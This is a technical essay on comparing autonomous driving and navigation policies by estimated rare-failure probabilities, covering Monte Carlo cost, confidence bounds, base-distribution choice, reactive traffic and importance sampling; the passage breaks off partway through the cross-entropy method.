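# Comparing autonomous navigation policies by their estimated rates of rare failure

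## Why average scores miss rare failures

An autonomous navigation policy is a trained controller that turns observations, such as camera images or range readings, into steering, speed or other actions. Such policies drive cars, fly drones and guide warehouse robots. Engineers do much of their testing in simulation, because real crashes are dangerous and, for a decent policy, uncommon. They run the policy in simulated situations and score the results. The average score is useful for many purposes, but not for comparing safety, because a crash that happens once in a hundred thousand runs barely changes the average. Two policies can have nearly the same average score and very different chances of a catastrophe. Comparing their safety requires estimating those small chances, which is a problem in rare-event simulation, the branch of statistics concerned with events too uncommon to study by ordinary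 sampling.

### The failure probability and the failure curve

A scenario, written x, specifies a value for everything the tester can vary. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested a driving policy on a simulated multi-lane highway. Each scenario set the other vehicles' starting positions and speeds and the habits of their simulated drivers. A rollout is one simulated run of a policy in one scenario.

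The tester draws scenarios from a probability distribution called the base distribution, P0, which should represent normal operation. O'Kelly and colleagues fitted the driving behaviour in their base distribution to recorded US highway traffic, so that simulated drivers usually behaved ordinarily and seldom wildly.

Each rollout gets a safety score, f(x), which is lower for more dangerous runs. On the highway, the score was the smallest time-to-collision during the run. Time-to-collision is roughly the number of seconds before the car would hit another vehicle if both carried on as they were. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) also simulated a rocket landing in gusty wind. Its score was the negative of the distance from the centre of the landing pad, so a wider miss scored lower. A rollout counts as a failure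 if its score is at or below the failure threshold, γ. For the rocket, γ was −15, so a landing 15 metres or more from the centre was a failure.

With these pieces in place, the failure probability of a policy is

p = P0(f(X) ≤ γ),

where the capital X stands for a scenario drawn at random from the base distribution. In words, p is the chance that a randomly drawn scenario ends in failure. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, define the same quantity as an integral: go through every possible scenario, keep those in which the vehicle fails, and add up their probabilities. The policy enters through f. Put a different controller into the same scenario and the score changes, so each policy has a p of its own even when both face the same P0.

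The choice of γ is partly a matter of judgement, and using a single value discards information. A failure curve keeps that information by plotting p against γ over a range of thresholds. The curve is the cumulative distribution function of the safety score, and it never falls as γ increases because a higher threshold still counts every run that failed at a lower one. The far left of the curve covers only catastrophes, while points further right also include runs that were merely bad.

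### Two policies with one average

Suppose each rollout of two policies, A and B, receives one of four scores: 95 for a clean run, 85 for a hesitant one, 40 for a near miss and 10 for a crash. The table gives the expected number of each in a million rollouts.

| Outcome (score) | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run (95) | 502,925 | 500,000 |
| Hesitant run (85) | 496,065 | 499,700 |
| Near miss (40) | 1,000 | 200 |
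| Crash (10) | 10 | 100 |
| Mean score | 89.9835 | 89.9835 |

Policies A and B have the same mean score, but B crashes ten times as often. Their standard deviations are also close, at 5.2 points for A and 5.1 for B, and a tester who took a narrower spread as a sign of reliability would choose B.

B's 90 extra crashes per million each lower the score by about 80 points, which reduces its mean by 0.007 points. A tiny shift in the share of clean runs or near misses can offset that. The difference is also too small to detect with 10,000 rollouts, because the standard error of the mean is about 0.05 points, seven times the effect of the extra crashes.

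The failure curves do separate the two policies, but they cross. At γ = 10, only crashes count as failures, and the failure probability is 10 in a million for A and 100 in a million for B. At γ = 40, near misses count as well, and the probabilities are 1,010 in a million for A and 300 in a million for B. Which policy is safer depends on how bad a run has to be to count as a failure, and somebody has to decide that before looking at the results.

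Sinha and colleagues found clearly different failure curves for two car-racing policies whose average rewards were 903 and 899.

### What it costs to count failures

The simplest way to estimate p is naive Monte Carlo, which means drawing N scenarios independently from the base distribution, running the policy in each, and computing the fraction that end in failure. For example, 12 failures in a million rollouts give an estimate of 0.000012.

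To see how accurate this is, score each rollout 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't. The average value of that number is p. Squaring a 0 or a 1 leaves it unchanged, so the average of the square is also p, and the variance is p − p², or p(1 − p). Averaging N independent rollouts divides the variance by N, which gives the estimate a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). What matters for a rare event is the size of this error next to p itself. Being wrong by 1 in 1,000 is harmless when p is a half and ruinous when p is 1 in 100,000. Dividing the standard error by p gives the relative error:

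relative error = √((1 − p)/(Np)).

When p is small, the factor 1 − p is close to 1. Solving the formula for N then shows that a relative error of ε requires about N = 1/(pε²) rollouts, which O'Kelly and colleagues also report. If p is 1 in 100,000 and the relative error is 10%, N is 1/(0.00001 × 0.01), or 10 million rollouts. The 10% is one standard error, so even with 10 million rollouts, a 95% confidence interval would extend about 20% either side of the estimate.

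Np is the expected number of failures, so the relative error is roughly one over the square root of the number of failures. The 10 million rollouts contain about 100 failures, which gives a relative error of about 10%. Reducing the error to 1% would take 10,000 failures and a billion rollouts. Each of the more than 9.9 million rollouts without a failure uses as much computing time as one with a failure, but these rollouts only help establish how rare failures are.

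Whether 10 million rollouts is practical depends on the simulator's speed. The racing simulation that Sinha and colleagues used took up to a minute per rollout. At that pace, 10 million rollouts would take one machine 19 years, or a thousand machines a week. A large company could do this once, but could hardly repeat it after every change to the policy.

The required number of rollouts also grows as the policy improves. If p falls by a factor of ten, the number of rollouts rises by the same factor, so the best policies are the hardest to measure. The number also rises when the tester lowers the threshold γ to count only worse accidents. If each step down in γ makes failure ten times rarer, each step requires ten times as many rollouts, and the sample size grows exponentially with the severity of the event. O'Kelly and colleagues point out that this exponential growth occurs whenever the safety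 score has a light tail, meaning that extreme values become rare very fast.

Even so, naive Monte Carlo gives estimates that are right on average, and it can run on any number of machines in parallel. The formula also has no term for the complexity of the policy or the number of quantities that describe a scenario. Faster samplers draw dangerous scenarios more often and then correct for this oversampling, but researchers still check them against a very large naive Monte Carlo run when that is feasible.

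### Two clean records

Often a tester runs a policy N times and sees no failures. The estimate of p is then zero, which is not credible, and the formula for relative error doesn't work because it needs a usable value of p. A different calculation can still draw information from the result.

If a policy fails with probability p on each rollout, the chance of N clean rollouts in a row is (1 − p)^N. The 95% upper confidence bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, since any larger p would make a clean record even less likely. Taking logarithms gives N × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is very nearly −3. For small p the left side is close to −Np, so the bound is about 3/N, a result known as the rule of three. A clean record of 10,000 rollouts therefore bounds p at about 3 in 10,000, and lowering the bound to 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean rollouts.

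*Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, a 2026 article from the classification and assurance company DNV, recommends reporting a bound of this general kind instead of stating only that testing found no failures. Critics can challenge a bound by examining the two assumptions it depends on, that the simulator resembles the real system and that the base distribution resembles real operation.

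A bound is still a poor basis for ranking two policies. If the invented policies A and B each get 10,000 rollouts and only crashes count as failures, A has a 90% chance of finishing them all without a crash and B has a 37% chance. In one test out of three, neither policy crashes. The tester then has the same upper bound for both, 3 in 10,000, which is three times B's true failure probability and thirty times A's, and can't tell from the data that B crashes ten times as often as A. In about one test in thirty, A crashes and B doesn't, which makes B look safer.

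Clean records of different lengths don't show which policy fails less often either. A policy with a million clean rollouts has an upper bound on p a hundred times lower than a policy with 10,000, but the whole gap may be due to the number of rollouts. Ranking the first policy ahead also requires evidence that the second policy's p is higher, and a clean record doesn't provide it.

### The same arithmetic on the road

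The argument first became widely known through road testing. In a 2016 RAND Corporation report, *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock asked how far autonomous cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. They measured exposure in miles, where a simulation would use scenarios, and took as their benchmark the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles.

To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the human rate, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a single death. This distance comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the death rate per mile. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. Measuring the rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths expected along the way, and the same fleet would need 400 years. To have an 80% chance of showing that a fleet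 with a death rate 20% below the human rate was better, the tester would need 11 billion miles, or 215 billion if the rate were only 5% lower. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode by then.

Kalra and Paddock acknowledge that those figures make the method look better than it is, because the calculation treats the human rate as exactly known. Comparing two policies requires even more failures, because both rates are uncertain.

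Ten years later, Waymo's robotaxis have driven enough to compare their rates of injuries and ordinary crashes with those of human drivers. The company, which grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injury or death than its benchmark for human drivers in the same areas, or about 3 such crashes where the benchmark predicts 58. Those are the company's own figures, but an independent study described in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) also found a large gap, with 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers over roughly 50 million miles. Kalra and Paddock had expected that enough driving could reveal large improvements in these events, since they are far more common than deaths.

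Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths. In *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues put the US rate for 2024 at 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over Waymo's entire mileage. The right benchmark for city streets would differ somewhat, but with about three deaths expected, the difference could still be due to chance if Waymo's fleet had only one. Scanlon and colleagues add that, as of December 2025, very few companies had driven far enough for statistical testing of any kind.

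Waymo's figures also can't be used to rank one release against the next, because they pool the miles of successive software and hardware releases. Splitting the miles by release would weaken the statistics. A developer choosing between two candidate policies needs to know which fails less often before either has driven on a road, so failures have to be counted in simulation.

### Searching for failures, and proving there are none

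Counting rare failures takes many simulator runs, so two alternatives may seem attractive. Falsification means searching for any scenario x with f(x) ≤ γ. An optimiser can search directly for low scores and may find a crash in a few hundred runs where random sampling would need a hundred thousand. Formal verification means proving that no scenario in a stated set leads to a failure. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish both from estimating the failure probability.

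A proof that a policy is free of failures would be the best evidence, where one can get it. But verification works from a mathematical model of the system and has to account for everything the system could do. Researchers had managed this for small neural networks by 2020, when Corso and colleagues judged that networks with millions or billions of parameters were generally too large. Driving adds the difficulty of defining "correct" behavior, which faster computers won't remove. O'Kelly and colleagues imagine a car that runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck coming up behind it. Whether that was correct depends on whom it endangered and on which exceptions the specification includes. And because no policy can avoid every crash that another driver causes, even a perfect verifier would find that every driving policy on the market can fail in open traffic.

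A proof also covers only the scenarios in its stated set. Sinha and colleagues tested a neural-network controller for a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill. Other researchers had proved that the controller would score above 90 from every starting position in a certain range if the car started at rest. Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random starting velocity, which the proof did not cover, and ran 50 million naive Monte Carlo rollouts. The controller scored 90 or less in 1.6 of every 100,000.

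Falsification has the opposite weakness. In city traffic, as Sinha and colleagues remark, it is trivial to show that failures exist, so finding one doesn't distinguish one policy from another. Counting failures is also unreliable, because the count depends on how hard and how cleverly someone searched, and it gives a very unlikely failure the same weight as a common one. Suppose a search finds forty separate groups of failing scenarios for one policy, each with a probability of 1 in a billion under the base distribution, and a single group for a second policy, with a probability of 1 in 100,000. The second policy fails through its one known group 250 times as often as the first fails through all forty.

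Software engineers encountered this problem long ago. Zhao and colleagues cite E. Adams's study of large IBM systems, in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing any number of those faults would hardly change how often the software failed. Zhao and colleagues raise the same objection to coverage, the share of catalogued situations that a test campaign has tried, because even 100% coverage leaves the remaining risk unknown.

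Corso and colleagues also describe a refinement of falsification that looks for the most likely failure, the failing scenario with the highest probability density under the base distribution. This steers the search away from freak accidents and is a sensible guide to what to repair first. But it doesn't give the failure rate p, because thousands of other failures, each a little less likely, can together account for most of p.

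Estimation is the only one of these tasks that measures how often a policy fails, so it can distinguish between two policies that both sometimes fail. The result also depends on the test conditions. The hill-climbing controller's failure probability was zero with the car at rest and 1.6 in 100,000 with a slight push, although the controller was unchanged. Two policies' failure probabilities are therefore comparable only when they are estimated using the same base distribution, safety score and threshold.

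## Defining the shared test

Comparing two policies starts with choosing one base distribution, safety score and threshold for both. More rollouts reduce the random error in an estimated failure rate, but they don't correct a mistake in these choices.

### Building a base distribution

The simplest base distributions describe one manoeuvre with a few numbers. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, built one for cut-ins, in which a car in the next lane moves in front of the car under test. They extracted 11,701 cut-ins from Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded traffic, and measured the gap and the difference in speed between the two cars as each cut-in began. If the car cutting in keeps a constant speed, those two numbers determine the scenario, and their joint distribution in the recordings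 is the base distribution.

A tester who departs from that distribution without correcting for it no longer measures a failure probability. Liu and colleagues wanted to know whether a policy could handle each of 14 manoeuvres at all, so they picked hard cases more often than they occur in traffic. Autoware, the open-source driving system they tested, collided in 71% of the runs in which an oncoming car strayed into its lane. It evidently handles that situation badly, but the 71% doesn't measure how often it would crash on an ordinary drive.

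In 2018, O'Kelly and colleagues built a much larger base distribution for their highway simulator, which reproduced about 2 km of Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, with the car under test and five others. Every car started between 80 and 120 metres along the road, within 25 centimetres of its lane's centre, pointing within 3.6 degrees of straight ahead, and moving at 10 to 20 metres per second (about 22 to 45 mph). They used the same humped curve within each range, favouring the middle and falling to zero at both ends. They call this distribution "postulated". A failure that requires a start outside these ranges, such as one at 25 metres per second, adds nothing to p.

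To model the other drivers, O'Kelly and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate the drivers in video of real traffic on that stretch of road. Simple copying tends to fail when a simulated car gets into a position that no recorded driver was in. The researchers therefore trained each driver network against a second network, which learned to distinguish simulated driving from real driving, and rewarded the driver network when the second network classified its driving as real. Earlier research had found that this kind of imitation reproduces human rates of lane changes, hard braking and collisions reasonably well.

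One trained network would give one driving style, but a base distribution needs a range of them, so O'Kelly and colleagues trained several networks. Each network's final layer has 404 weights, because it produces four outputs (a mean and a variance each for throttle and steering) and each output has 100 incoming connections and a constant. They fitted a 404-dimensional normal distribution to these weights. For each new scenario, they drew one set of weights from that distribution and used it for all five surrounding cars.

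This is an ingenious way to get a continuous range of drivers, but the range is only loosely tied to how much real drivers vary. The networks differ because training turned out differently each time, and there were fewer networks than weights to fit. The frequency of reckless drivers in the simulator therefore depends on the tail of a fitted curve, and rare-event estimates rely heavily on that tail. Ideally, the frequency would depend on a count of reckless drivers.

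### Calibrating traffic to crash records

The I-80 scenarios fix the starting positions and the driving style, and the rest follows. For longer drives in a city, it is more practical to generate the traffic one moment at a time. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, describe such a model, which they used to simulate Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. The simulated track has six signalled intersections, three roundabouts and a stretch of main road. At each time step k, every surrounding vehicle draws an action u(k) from a distribution that depends on the current state of the traffic, s(k). The probability of a whole drive is the probability of its starting state multiplied by the probabilities of all the actions:

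P(x) = P(s(0)) × P(u(0) | s(0)) × P(u(1) | s(1)) × …

Driving data can supply the action probabilities for ordinary driving. But recorded traffic contains so few crashes that a model fitted to it may have the wrong crash rate. Liu and colleagues therefore added human error to the simulation. At each time step, every simulated driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. These lapses are enough to produce dangerous cut-ins, red-light running and conflicts in roundabouts.

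The next step is to decide how often drivers should make each kind of error. Liu and colleagues multiply the starting probability of error type i by a factor Iᵢ. They assume that the crashes an error causes rise in proportion to how often drivers make it, which gives a predicted frequency for each crash type k:

predicted frequency of type k = Σᵢ Aₖᵢ Iᵢ

Here Aₖᵢ is the contribution of error i to crashes of type k. An optimiser chooses factors between 0.5 and 2 that bring the predicted frequencies as close as possible to the recorded ones. The proportionality assumption holds only for small changes, so the researchers repeatedly rerun the simulation and recalibrate until the crash frequencies settle.

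The resulting traffic had 2.93 crashes per million miles, against 3.00 in Michigan crash records from 2016 to 2021. Its mix of crash types and locations also resembled records from Ann Arbor. The match is weaker evidence that the model is faithful than Liu and colleagues take it to be, because the calibration pushes the simulated frequency of every crash type towards the recorded one. If the frequency of every type is right, so is the total. The calibration may have targeted only each type's share of all crashes. In that case it would not have fixed the total, but the matching mix of crash types would be a result of the fitting. In describing the comparison, Liu and colleagues don't mention holding back any crash records from the calibration.

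So the 2.93 mostly shows that the calibration worked. An independent check would be to fit the error rates to the earlier years and predict the later years, or to fit them in one city and predict another. Liu and colleagues had no real data to compare with the model's traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

Even a correct crash rate would not determine how often other drivers' attention lapses or for how long. Many short lapses and fewer long ones could both produce three crashes per million miles, but they would affect some policies differently. A policy that relies on other drivers to notice their mistakes would do well if lapses were short and badly if they were long.

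### Choosing what to measure

The safety score can also bias a comparison. One example is the smallest time-to-collision, which the I-80 simulator uses as its score. The time-to-collision is −r/ṙ, where r is the distance to another vehicle and ṙ is the rate at which that distance is changing. The minus sign makes the result positive when the cars approach each other, because ṙ is then negative. To compute the time-to-collision, the simulator casts rays from the centre of the car under test and measures the distance to any vehicle each ray hits.

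Time-to-collision is measured from the centre of the car under test, so it is still above zero when another car hits the body. In a car 4.6 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, the centre is 0.9 metres from the side and 2.3 metres from the bumper. If another vehicle closes in at 5 metres per second, the time-to-collision at impact is 0.18 seconds at the side and 0.46 seconds at the bumper. The run ends at impact, so the score can't fall any further. With γ at 0.2 seconds, the side impact counts as a failure but the bumper impact doesn't.

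O'Kelly and colleagues noticed this and reported that sideswipes were frequent among the failures at low thresholds. Their example videos include a crash and a near miss that both scored 0.23, as well as crashes that scored 0.30, 0.42 and 0.56. With γ at 0.25, one of the thresholds they used, the near miss counts as a failure and the three higher-scoring crashes do not. A policy that tended to drift sideways would look worse on this test than one that tended to hit the car ahead, even if the second policy crashed more often.

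The simulator lets the tester use a different score, and a better one for this purpose isn't hard to construct. The score could be the smallest gap between the cars' bodies when they miss each other, and minus the speed of impact when they hit. Then every crash scores below every miss, harder crashes score below milder ones, and a threshold of zero means "any crash".

### How a wrong base distribution reverses a ranking

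Because both policies face the same test, errors in the base distribution cancel out in a comparison if the policies fail in the same situations, but they may not otherwise. If every dangerous scenario is twice as common in reality as in the simulator, both failure probabilities double and the ranking stays the same.

Trouble starts when the policies fail in different places. Zhao and colleagues write the failure probability as a sum over regions of the scenario space:

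p = θ₁w₁ + θ₂w₂ + … + θₙwₙ

Here wᵢ is the probability that a scenario falls in region i and θᵢ is the chance that the policy fails there. Suppose policy A always fails in region 1 and nowhere else, while policy B always fails in region 2 and nowhere else. The base distribution gives region 1 a probability of 2 in 100,000 and region 2 a probability of 1 in 100,000. A's failure probability is then twice B's, so B looks safer.

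Now suppose region 2 is really three times as common as the base distribution implies. B's true failure probability is then 3 in 100,000 and A's is still 2 in 100,000, so A is safer.

More simulation would only make the wrong answer look more certain. In 10 million rollouts per policy, A would fail about 200 times and B about 100 times. The standard error of the difference would be about 17, so B would appear better by almost six standard errors.

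The mistake would also be hard to notice in traffic data. A tester who examined 100,000 recorded scenarios would expect to see region 2 once if the base distribution were right and three times if it were wrong. Even if it were wrong, there is a 20% chance that the tester would see region 2 once or not at all. A simulator can match ordinary traffic almost perfectly and still be off by a factor of three in the regions that decide the comparison. Roads also change, as Zhao and colleagues point out, so frequencies that were right last year may not be right now.

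If one policy has the lower failure rate in every region, its overall rate is also lower, whatever the regions' frequencies are, provided the scenarios within each region are realistic. If neither policy is better in every region, the tester can report how large an error in the frequencies would change the ranking. In this example, an error of a factor of two is enough, and few people would trust a traffic model to estimate the frequencies of its rarest situations that accurately.

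### Replayed and reactive traffic

Much driving simulation starts from recordings of real drives. In the simplest kind, the policy under test replaces the original driver, and every other vehicle repeats its recorded movements. The traffic is realistic until the policy drives differently from the original driver. If the policy slows down where the original driver kept going, the car behind can hit it, because that car repeats its recorded movements and can't brake in response.

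In *AETHER* (November 2026), Li, Zhao and colleagues measured how much this distorts the results. They reconstructed recorded city drives in 3D so that a policy could receive camera images and laser scans from wherever it went. They then tested four published driving policies, running each episode once with replayed traffic and once with reactive traffic. A reactive vehicle follows its recorded path and speed until something blocks it, then brakes, and later catches up with its recorded schedule. They counted a collision as the tested policy's fault unless its car was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. The table gives the number of episodes with each kind of collision.

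| Policy | At fault, replayed | At fault, reactive | Not at fault, replayed | Not at fault, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
| All (656 paired episodes) | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

Reactive traffic removed nearly all the collisions that weren't the policy's fault. Under replay, 98% of those were rear-end crashes, and only 6% followed hard braking by the tested car, so an attentive following driver could presumably have avoided most of them. At-fault collisions rose from 113 to 139 with reactive traffic. The paper's abstract attributes this rise to under-counting in replay, but the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −2 to +10 percentage points, so the rise could easily be due to chance.

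Li and colleagues ranked four policies by an overall driving score and found the same order in replayed and reactive traffic, although policies next to each other were too close to separate. Ranking by total collisions gives a different result. VAD has the fewest in replayed traffic (70, against 78 to 82 for the others) but the most in reactive traffic (46, against 29 to 40). The gap in replayed traffic is small enough to be noise. But VAD had the most at-fault collisions in both conditions, so a tester who counted all collisions in replayed traffic might well have picked the policy that caused the most.

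The choice of reactive traffic model also has a large effect. When Li and colleagues replaced their traffic with three simple car-following vehicles, about half of the episodes switched between collision and no collision, compared with 5% to 6% when they repeated the same test. The replacement changed both the traffic's density and its behavior, so the two effects can't be separated. Nobody has yet tested whether Li and colleagues' own reactive traffic matches real driving.

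The images are another source of error because they degrade as the car leaves the recorded path. Li and colleagues treat a moment as trustworthy only if the car is within 2 or 3 metres of that path, depending on the policy, and within 10 degrees of its heading. Only 64% of the at-fault collisions under reactive traffic happened at such moments. Counting only those collisions reduces VAD's total from 46 to about 23 (51%) and UniAD's from 29 to about 22 (76%). VAD had the stricter distance limit, so the two figures aren't quite comparable, but much of its apparent disadvantage comes from collisions at moments when the images may have been unreliable.

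Reactive traffic also changes what it means for two policies to take the same test. Once the policies act differently, the vehicles around them do too, and the two runs diverge. The policies can still share the starting state, the rule by which other road users respond, and the random numbers that rule uses. If one policy then gets into more dangerous situations than the other, that is a legitimate part of its result. Liu and colleagues give the example of lingering in another car's blind spot, which makes a dangerous cut-in more likely.

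### Checking simulation against real driving

Real driving can correct a simulated result, and a modest amount of it goes a long way if the simulator is good. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a standard statistical technique called control variates. They start with n scenarios for which they have both a real measurement, F, and a simulated one, G. They add k further scenarios that they have only simulated, with results G′. Their estimate of the real average is

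(1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ

where β sets how much weight the simulator gets. Suppose the n real drives happened to be easier than usual. Their simulated versions will then look easier than the other k simulated scenarios, and the formula shifts the real average to compensate. A simulator that is always too optimistic by the same amount does no harm, because the error enters once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign.

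If the tester chooses the best β, the variance of the estimate is

(Var(F)/n) × (1 − ρ²k/(k + n))

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. With no correlation the simulator is useless, and the variance is the same as for the real drives alone. With perfect correlation and unlimited simulation, the variance falls to zero.

Luo and colleagues tried this on real driving through intersections, with 138 paired scenarios and 781 simulated ones. The correlation between simulated and real values of the closest distance to another vehicle was 0.995. The variance fell by 82.9%, and getting the same precision from real driving alone would have taken 807 drives. On curvy roads, with 75 pairs and 423 extra simulations, the variance fell by 69.5%. For a four-legged walking robot, the correlation between simulated and real errors in following speed commands was only 0.07, and the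 variance fell by 0.3%. Training a small model to predict the real error from the simulated one and the command raised the reduction to about 6%.

All of those results concern averages of quantities that vary from run to run. Suppose F is instead 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and the probability of a crash is 1 in 100,000. All 138 real drives will almost certainly score 0. There is then no correlation to measure, so the best estimate of β is zero and the simulator contributes nothing to the result. Luo and colleagues say that their method covers average performance, and they leave rare, severe outcomes to future work. The method is useful for showing that a simulator gets following distances right, but we would still have to assume that the simulator gets crash rates right too.

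Zhao and colleagues propose a check called risk estimation fidelity, which applies to the failure rate itself. The tester estimates the failure probability from real scenarios and again from simulated ones. The simulator passes if the two estimates differ by at most a tolerance ε with confidence of at least 1 − α.

In the paper's invented example, a failure is a near miss, the tolerance ε is 2 percentage points and the required confidence is 95%. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The difference is 1.15 points with a standard error of 0.88, which gives a probability of about 83% that the gap is within tolerance, so the simulator fails the test. Doubling the simulated scenarios to 4,000 gives 102 near misses and raises the probability to 91%, still too low. The tester then improves the simulator and sees 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios,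 which gives a probability just over 95%, enough to pass.

After that the tester can run 50,000 simulated scenarios and obtain a narrow 95% interval, from 2.69% to 2.98%, for the failure rate in the simulator. The 500 road scenarios alone are compatible with a real failure rate from about 1.8% to 5.0%. Zhao and colleagues split the gap between the two estimates into random error in the simulation, random error on the road, and the simulator's bias. More runs reduce the random errors but not the bias.

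The check is weak when failures are rare. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, then 500 road scenarios will almost always contain no failures. A simulator that never produces a failure would match that record and pass. Zhao and colleagues recognise this problem and conclude that trust in a simulator must also rest on the quality of its physical models and its development.

Validating the simulator for one policy doesn't validate it for another, either. In the rank-reversal example, the simulator gives policy A's failure probability correctly, at 2 in 100,000, so any amount of road testing with A would confirm it. The error is entirely in region 2, where only B fails, so a tester would have to check the simulator against real driving with both policies.

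### Why fleets on different roads don't share a test

Crash rates from public roads don't provide a shared test of two robotaxi fleets, because the fleets don't face the same distribution of scenarios. One may work in a dense city centre at night and the other in a sunny suburb. This problem remains even though the rates come from real driving rather than a simulator.

Suppose fleet X has 4 crashes per million miles downtown and 1 in the suburbs, while fleet Y has 5 and 1.5. X is safer in both places. But if X does 80% of its driving downtown and Y does 20%, their overall rates are 3.4 and 2.2 crashes per million miles, so Y appears much safer. The overall rate combines a fleet's failure rates (θᵢ in Zhao and colleagues' formula) with its region frequencies (wᵢ), and the fleets differ in both.

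Comparing the fleets separately downtown and in the suburbs would fix the problem in this example. A real comparison would also have to account for weather, time of day, speed limits, road layout and traffic density. Each split leaves fewer crashes in each group, and the rarest and worst kinds are the first to drop to zero. Waymo's comparison with human drivers in the same areas removes some of the difference in exposure, but two companies that operate in different cities share no area where they could be compared.

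A policy should get credit only for differences in exposure that result from its driving. It should get credit for a lower crash rate if its car meets fewer dangerous cut-ins because it stays out of blind spots, but not if the car meets fewer because its owner doesn't offer rides downtown. Public crash totals don't separate these causes. In a simulator, the tester can give both policies the same routes, weather and starting traffic, so that any remaining difference in exposure comes from how they drive.

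## Sampling dangerous scenarios more often and correcting for it

Even on a well-chosen test, almost all naive Monte Carlo rollouts are uneventful. Importance sampling draws scenarios from a proposal distribution that produces failures more often, then weights the results to correct for the change in sampling. If a scenario is 50 times as likely under the proposal as under the base distribution, a failure in it counts as one fiftieth of a failure.

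### The weighted estimate

Let p₀(x) be the density of scenario x under the base distribution and q(x) its density under the proposal. The indicator 1{f(x) ≤ γ} equals 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability is then

p = ∫ 1{f(x) ≤ γ} p₀(x) dx.

Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the value unchanged:

p = ∫ 1{f(x) ≤ γ} × [p₀(x)/q(x)] × q(x) dx.

The second integral is the average, over scenarios from the proposal, of the indicator times the importance weight w(x) = p₀(x)/q(x). The tester can therefore draw N scenarios from the proposal, run the policy in each, and compute

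p̂ = (1/N) Σ w(xᵢ) 1{f(xᵢ) ≤ γ}.

Each term has an expected value of p, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole test would be p. This requires q(x) to be above zero wherever the policy can fail under the base distribution. Otherwise, the estimate would leave out part of the integral.

A single test can still be far off. Renganathan and Booth (2026), in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*, give the variance of the estimate as

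(1/N) × (∫ 1{f(x) ≤ γ} p₀(x)²/q(x) dx − p²).

The integral becomes very large if the policy fails in scenarios where q is much smaller than p₀. Those scenarios rarely appear in the sample, but they have very large weights when they do.

The best possible proposal is the base distribution restricted to failures and rescaled so that its probabilities add up to 1:

q*(x) = 1{f(x) ≤ γ} p₀(x)/p.

Every scenario drawn from q* ends in failure and has weight p₀(x)/q*(x) = p. Every term in the estimate therefore equals p, so the variance is zero and a single rollout gives the exact answer. But writing down q* requires knowing p and which scenarios fail, so q* is useful only as a target for proposals that a tester can build.

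### A one-dimensional example

Suppose scenarios differ only in x, which is how hard the car ahead brakes, measured in standard deviations from the average. The base distribution of x is standard normal. The policy crashes whenever x is 4 or more, which has a probability of 3.17 in 100,000.

An obvious proposal is a normal distribution with the same spread, centred on m instead of 0. The weight is then exp(m²/2 − mx). With m = 4, a scenario at the failure threshold (x = 4) has a weight of exp(−8), or 0.00034, and scenarios with harder braking have lower weights. The integral in the variance formula equals exp(m²) times the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 4 + m, which gives the following requirements.

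| Centre of proposal (m) | Share of draws that fail | Rollouts for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive Monte Carlo) | 0.003% | 3.2 million |
| 4 | 50% | 451 |
| 6 | 98% | 3,175 |
| 10 | nearly 100% | 21 billion |

Centring the proposal on the edge of failure reduces the number of rollouts needed by a factor of 7,000. Moving it much further out, to m = 10, makes nearly every draw a crash but worsens the estimate. Most of these crashes are so severe that they almost never happen under the base distribution, while the milder crashes just above 4, which make up most of p, are hardly ever sampled. With 1,000 rollouts, the estimate would usually be more than 100,000 times too low.

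The number of failures a sampler finds is a poor measure of how well it estimates p. A good proposal produces different failures in roughly the same proportions, relative to one another, as the base distribution does.

### The cross-entropy method

Nobody knows in advance where a real policy will fail, so the cross-entropy method finds a proposal by trial and error. The tester chooses a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, such as normal distributions with any mean, then proceeds as follows.

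1. Draw a batch of scenarios from the current proposal, starting with the base distribution, and run the policy in each.
2. Keep the worst-scoring fraction ρ of the batch. The mildest score kept becomes a temporary failure threshold. If it would be stricter than the real threshold γ, use γ.
3. Give each kept scenario its importance weight, p₀ divided by the current proposal density.
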